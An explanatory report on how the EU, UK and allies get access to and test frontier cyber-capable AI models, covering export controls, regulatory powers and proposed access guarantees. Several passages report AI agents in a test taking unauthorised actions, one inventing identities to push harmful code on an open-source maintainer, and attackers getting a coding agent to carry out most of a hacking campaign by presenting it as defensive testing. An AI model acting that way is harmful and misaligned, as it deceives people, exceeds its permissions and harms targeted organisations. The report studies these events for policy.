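Companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If the companies are right, the Commission could act only after a model's launch. That would be a serious weakness for open-weight models, which no company can recall.

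The Commission has even less power over a model that a company keeps out of the EU. In April CMS thought it unclear whether the act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used elsewhere to hack European systems. The act covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply to such a model. But Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

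Even if the act did apply, it wouldn't help European defenders who complained that they couldn't get Mythos at all. The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the European market. None of the listed powers lets the Commission order a company to admit a hospital or a security agency to its trusted access programme.

The Commission could argue that properly evaluating Fable, the public version of Mythos, requires testing it without its safeguards, as AISI and CAISI do with other models. Officials would then learn roughly what Mythos can do, but European companies still couldn't use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

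In its July plan the Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the strongest models. It promised a European Blueprint by the end of 2026 that would set out which organisations should qualify for access and what security they need. The Blueprint would also include a way for companies to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and steps for the EU to take if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. But it will be guidance and will create no new duties for companies. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the plan would bring no new legislation.

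### How ENISA got access to Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that AISI was the only organisation outside the United States with early access to Mythos Preview. After several weeks of talks, Anthropic offered the EU access at a meeting in San Francisco in late May, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June.

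The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. That access was sensitive because testing a hacking model on EU networks could show an American company where those networks are weak.

Eleven days later, the US export controls cut off foreign access. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, but foreign institutions still didn't know whether they could use Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Bertuzzi reported on 7 July that ENISA had gained restricted access through Project Glasswing, but this was probably premature, because the Commission didn't announce access until 10 September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier then confirmed that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is testing it now". Anthropic declined to comment.

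By then, 156 days had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is longer than the low end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, so ENISA may have had little or no head start left. Anthropic had already produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the Commission said ENISA would not get.

ENISA has since widened its testing to include GPT-6 Astra, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. By October it was testing models from the French company Mistral for their ability to find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

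The results have not yet changed ENISA's official view of the threat. In November it again rated the cyber threat to the EU as "substantial", but the rating covers the two years to July 2026 and leaves out the effect of AI, which ENISA is still studying. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Earlier access to Mythos would have done little for their customers unless the providers also patched faster.

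### The UK's access depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but it got access to Mythos months before ENISA did. Bertuzzi suggests that companies favour AISI because it lacks this power, so they can show it a model without showing a regulator who might fine them.

In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with versions it didn't offer to the public and internal security information. The researchers tried to bypass early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. Testers who first get access after launch can still find weaknesses, but users will already have the model.

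Anthropic can also stop sharing at any time. In September the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the report and adds that only selected US organisations could use the model at the time. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, but did not confirm or deny the report.

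Neither side has publicly explained the decision. One possible reason is an earlier AISI test that went wrong. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, and Mythos 5 was involved in all but two of them. One agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations, and it may have withheld Mythos 5.1 for the same reason. US restrictions alone don't explain the decision well, because AISI tested Mythos 5 when it too was limited to selected US organisations.

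Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test doesn't predict how the model behaves in real use. Britain lost the chance to have AISI test that improvement independently before anyone relied on it.

On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would extend two pilots in which frontier models helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. It will also consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and will prepare for incidents involving autonomous agents. By then AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government. The British government didn't name the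 models or explain the US role. If AISI needed American agreement, its access now depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he has no new power to enforce this. The government will "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It will work out the details with members of parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. Any new duties might therefore fall on hospitals and utilities instead of on the companies that release the models.

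| Arrangement | Binding on the developer? | Does it give a say before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act powers | Yes, for models offered in the EU | Companies dispute this |
| EU access Blueprint | No | Possibly early notice of access programmes |
| ENISA's testing | Only through what the two sides agree | None so far with Mythos |
| AISI's testing | No | Yes, when the developer agrees |
| UK measures of 12 October | No | No |

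### How the June controls affected allies

Allied businesses and governments lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning in June. Woodward and Rogoyski note that they usually had no contractual remedy. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, and some had to stop mid-task. Few had planned for the law to forbid a supplier to continue, because continuity plans usually cover suppliers that fail. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

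American customers lost the models too, but from 26 June selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a shared crisis. Selected US organisations still had an advantage in September, more than two months after Commerce lifted the formal controls, because only they could use Mythos 5.1.

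Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate standing guarantees like those that countries seek for energy and defence supplies. Under these guarantees, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, and offer remedies if it cut off their access. It would also encourage developers to build schemes that preserve access for allied cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when everyone else loses it.

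This seems workable, because Commerce did something similar for American organisations in June. Under the proposal, an agency such as ENISA could have been on the list from the start.

Allies might not be able to trust such a guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves cite satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They therefore also advise governments to arrange at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and to keep an open-weight model on their own machines. Running an open-weight model as a fallback is still expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national facilities to run such models would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars.

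They admit they are generalising from a single episode that lasted less than three weeks. The controls may turn out to be an aberration, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a tool after showing that it works.

### The case for restricting foreign access

The US government had good reasons to worry about foreign users. Bertuzzi reports that American security agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within a few hours. A hostile state with the same access might have found them too.

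Foreign states have also misused American models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers presented the work to Anthropic's coding agent as defensive testing, and the agent then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and nobody has independently verified Anthropic's account. Still, the case shows why a government might not want to rely on a company's safeguards alone.

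Each additional foreign user also gives attackers another account to steal. But nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous. The attackers in the 2025 campaign used ordinary commercial accounts, and companies struggle to establish where the person behind an account comes from. Security is therefore a fairly strong reason to limit Mythos to a few vetted users, wherever they are, but a much weaker reason to exclude an allied security agency, which can vet its own staff and already handles secrets.

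### China's models and the incident channel

Open-weight models give other countries a way around American decisions, and several of the best are Chinese. Any government with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 without American permission, although the model was clearly weaker than its closed rivals at building exploits. But China could restrict its companies' next models. In July, the United States was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. If it pressed its allies to adopt the same limits, it could end up controlling their access to these models too.

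The United States and China have started to talk directly. Axios reported that in September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks. The channel could help if one country's model attacked systems in the other. But it is useful only after something has gone wrong, and third countries have no obvious part in it.

### Could any existing forum consult within weeks?

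No existing forum seems able to consult several governments about a release within weeks and oblige the developer to answer them. The United Nations was due to open its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. It includes almost every country, but a large diplomatic meeting can't be timed to individual model releases. Chatham House also notes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took more than two years to correct their rules on intrusion software.

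The G7, a group of seven large democracies, would be small enough to act faster. This summer, its members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the strongest models. Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and the rest. The scheme would also mainly address who gets a model rather than whether the model is ready for release.

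The Commission's AI Office has the best legal position, at least for models that companies plan to sell in the EU. Signatories to the Code of Practice must finish their risk assessment two weeks before launch and give the office any reports from outside evaluators. Even if a company sent everything on the day it finished, the office would have only two weeks to respond. The Commission doesn't expect to have its planned European evaluation capacity until 2027, and most leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere.

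AISI and CAISI have shown that two governments can complete a joint technical assessment quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July, when there was still time to object. But they had no procedure for collecting objections from other governments, and Moonshot had no duty to answer any.

Governments can also react to a warning within a day. On 2 December, US agencies urged companies and governments to upgrade their encryption quickly, after Anthropic said its models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems that some encryption depends on. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the call. British, German and EU officials responded the next day, and the British and German agencies agreed with the US agencies that there was no immediate threat. Public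 accounts don't show whether the Europeans had any warning before the announcement.
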